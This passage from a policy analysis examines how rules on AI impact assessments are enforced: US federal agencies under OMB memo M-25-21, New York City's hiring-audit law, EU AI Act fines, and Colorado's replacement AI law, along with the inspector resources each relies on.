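The memo sets no penalty for an agency that ignores it. It states that it creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't use it to sue an agency for skipping the assessment. The agency decides whether a system is high-impact, whether it complies and whether to grant a waiver. OMB can ask for the paperwork, but it will rarely know more about a system than the agency has told it. Research that Das and colleagues cite found that nearly half of the agencies' compliance plans for the 2024 memo didn't explain how the agencies would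 make their inventories complete.

### What agencies did in April 2026

For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared the answers with the agencies' inventories.

| Agency | What it did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment | No gap reported |
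| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short | No gap reported |
| NASA | Said it had removed non-compliant uses | Its one high-impact use had no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use after a pilot | The other two had no information on appeals |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact | Its one deployed high-impact use hadn't met every requirement |
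| Energy | Reclassified two deployed uses as not high-impact | Gave FedScoop no comment |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services | Published no update | Any public sign of compliance |

Some systems did stop, and most published assessments can't be shown to have had that effect. However, FedScoop gives no total, and systems retired near the deadline may have been retired for other reasons. NASA and the EPA seem to have kept high-impact systems running without meeting the requirements, which the memo allows only with a waiver. NASA's spokesperson said its system had the proper guardrails.

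The departments with no update included some of the most intrusive users of AI. One was Homeland Security, whose Mobile Fortify lets agents photograph a person and match their biometrics against a database. The department had been partially shut down for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the shutdown didn't excuse it, because officials had known the deadline was coming. Agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024.

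FedScoop found that most agencies' inventories didn't mention waivers. In the one example it describes, the Energy Department waived independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although the tool didn't need a waiver because the department had already classified it as not high-impact. Waivers may be rare because the memo requires a risk assessment of the specific system, a report to OMB within 30 days and a new certification every year. Reclassifying a system requires none of these, so an agency short of time has a reason to reclassify instead. Some reclassifications are probably right (the Energy Department's two were Microsoft Copilot products), but a waiver at least identifies which requirement the agency hasn't met.

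Strict enforcement might also have deprived patients of useful checks. If OMB had ordered the VA to switch off all 90 of its uses because of blank fields, doctors would have lost tools that help them review colonoscopies and breast examinations. Reviewing the most dangerous systems first would reduce this problem, as it would for city surveillance tools.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates or employees for promotion. These employers must get an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The law bans the use of unaudited tools, but nobody checks for an audit before an employer starts using one. The fine is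 up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose audit shows a large gap between groups can publish the result and keep using the tool, unless discrimination law prohibits it.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The 373 employers without a posted audit did not necessarily break the law. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if its score is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other criterion or is used to overrule a human conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool is covered and don't have to publish their reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer with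 no posted audit has no tool, an exempt tool or one it is using illegally. As with the federal "principal basis" test, a company can avoid the audit by saying that a recruiter weighs the score against other factors.

In December 2025 State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city's enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from the compliance site RiskTemplate, is not the strongest source, but it reports that the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the city had found one. The word "potential" matters, for the reason that *Null Compliance* gives, but the auditors were evidently much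 better at noticing problems than the city department that enforces the law.

The low chance of detection weakens the fine. Suppose an audit costs $20,000, and an employer skips it and uses its tool every day for a year. At the maximum rates, the employer would owe $546,500. But if the city reviews one employer in 100 and notices one breach in 17, the expected fine is about $320. A purely self-interested employer would pay for the audit only if it thought its chance of being caught was above roughly one in 27. Many employers comply for other reasons, such as fear of a discrimination lawsuit, but the fine adds little incentive.

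The Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says that the city had particular trouble when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. Their candidates often don't know that a tool screened them, so they don't complain. The city might do better to ask hiring-tool vendors for customer lists and check those employers first.

The city requires less of its own agencies. Another state audit found that risk assessments of the city's AI tools were voluntary and that the city relied on agencies to report which tools they use, according to City & State (2026).

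### Fines under the AI Act

The EU's fines are much larger. A deployer that breaches its duties under Article 26 of the AI Act, such as assigning competent people to oversee a high-risk system, can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. Article 99, which sets these fines, doesn't list the duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27, so the penalty for skipping that assessment depends on national law. The Act does set a ceiling of €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover for giving a misleading answer when a regulator asks for information, including information about an assessment.

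Each member state also decides how far regulators may fine its public authorities. The GDPR left a similar choice. Germany generally exempts its public bodies, while the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its handling of nationality data in the childcare benefits scandal. Fining a public body only moves money within the state, and the Dutch fine came after the government had resigned, so its main value was probably the official finding of a violation. Regulators can also order a deployer to correct a system or stop using it, which matters more when a benefits agency can't be fined.

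None of this has been tested on high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments postponed the duties for listed uses, such as employment and public benefits, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They postponed the duties for high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A deployer that skips its assessment before its duties apply does not breach Article 27.

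### Colorado drops the assessment

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, SB 24-205, would have required private deployers to assess high-risk systems every year. Legislators postponed it from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. After a federal lawsuit challenged the law, the attorney general said he wouldn't enforce it that summer. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links both the change and the EU's decision to delay its own AI Act to wider worries about over-regulation.

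Colorado's replacement AI law does not require an impact assessment. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the other duties that were dropped, including reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, a risk management programme and a report to the attorney general within 90 days. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a deployer to give notice that it uses an automated tool and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, to explain the tool's role. The person can then ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. Colorado has replaced an institutional safeguard with case-by-case review. Its definition of a real review is better than most, but a deployer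 does not have to show that its reviewers catch errors.

The explanation after an adverse decision is an improvement in one respect, because it tells people what New York's candidates often don't know. But people can't sue under Colorado's new law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, he must first give a deployer 60 days to fix any violation he thinks can be fixed, unless it was knowing or repeated.

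The law also has large gaps for the systems discussed here. It exempts fraud prevention, and Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports the state's view that it doesn't apply to state and local governments. A county's fraud score would fall outside the law for both reasons.

Even the remaining duties may not be enforced on time. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a federal court has temporarily barred the attorney general from starting enforcement, with his agreement. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that participants at the October hearing on the rules still disagreed about what counts as meaningful human review and when a tool materially influences a decision. The attorney general has also said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing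 the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) argues that this promise doesn't bind the attorney general and gives companies nothing concrete to plan around. Crenshaw asks for a grace period of at least 12 months. The promise should worry claimants too, because a deployer's careless failure to ever check its tool may be neither egregious nor intentional.

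### Who has to act first

These rules differ most in what happens when everybody does nothing.

| Rule | Who must act first | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before use, as for new drugs | The company or agency that wants the system | The system stays off |
| Stop-use deadline, as in M-25-21 | The agency that already runs the system | The system keeps running |
| Fine, as in New York and the EU | An inspector, who has to find the breach | The system keeps running |
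| Notice and time to repair, as in Colorado | The attorney general, who then usually waits 60 days | The system keeps running |

Requiring approval before use gives the applicant a reason to produce evidence quickly, because the applicant bears the burden of delay. With a fine, that burden falls on the people the system affects. In practice, M-25-21 works more like an unenforced fine than the ban on unassessed systems it appears to be, because the agency that wants to keep a system is also responsible for switching it off.

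Someone outside the agency could enforce the stop-use rule instead. OMB could refuse to release money for a high-impact system until it had received the assessment. A statute could also let anyone refused a benefit have the decision set aside if the agency had never published the assessment. The claimant would only have to show that the assessment was unpublished, which is far easier than proving that a model is biased. Either rule would need an exception for systems whose sudden loss would hurt people, and agencies would try to broaden it. Agencies would still have a motive to classify systems as harmless, so the outside body would need to check a sample of those classifications.

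### Inspectors

Fines depend on inspectors with enough time and skill. Colorado's legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the new law would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, or roughly 830 hours. If one investigation took 100 hours, the extra money would pay for about eight a year, out of all the employers, lenders, landlords and insurers in the state that use such tools. Writing rules will also take up some of those hours. Later years may be better, because the law will apply for only half of that budget year and the department can use its existing staff.

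The skills needed to enforce a rule depend on the breach. Anyone can check whether an employer has posted an audit. Judging whether the audit used the right data takes much more expertise, and testing the tool itself, as the Colorado county did with its child-protection score, takes even more. The AI Act requires member states to give their regulators enough staff who understand AI, data and fundamental rights, but it doesn't set a minimum number of staff. Member states must also report on these resources every two years.

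From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many actions he has brought, how many deployers he gave time to repair a violation, and how many of those failed to repair it. These figures will be useful, but they will cover only the violations his office finds. New York City learned how many violations it had missed only after a second team of auditors checked.
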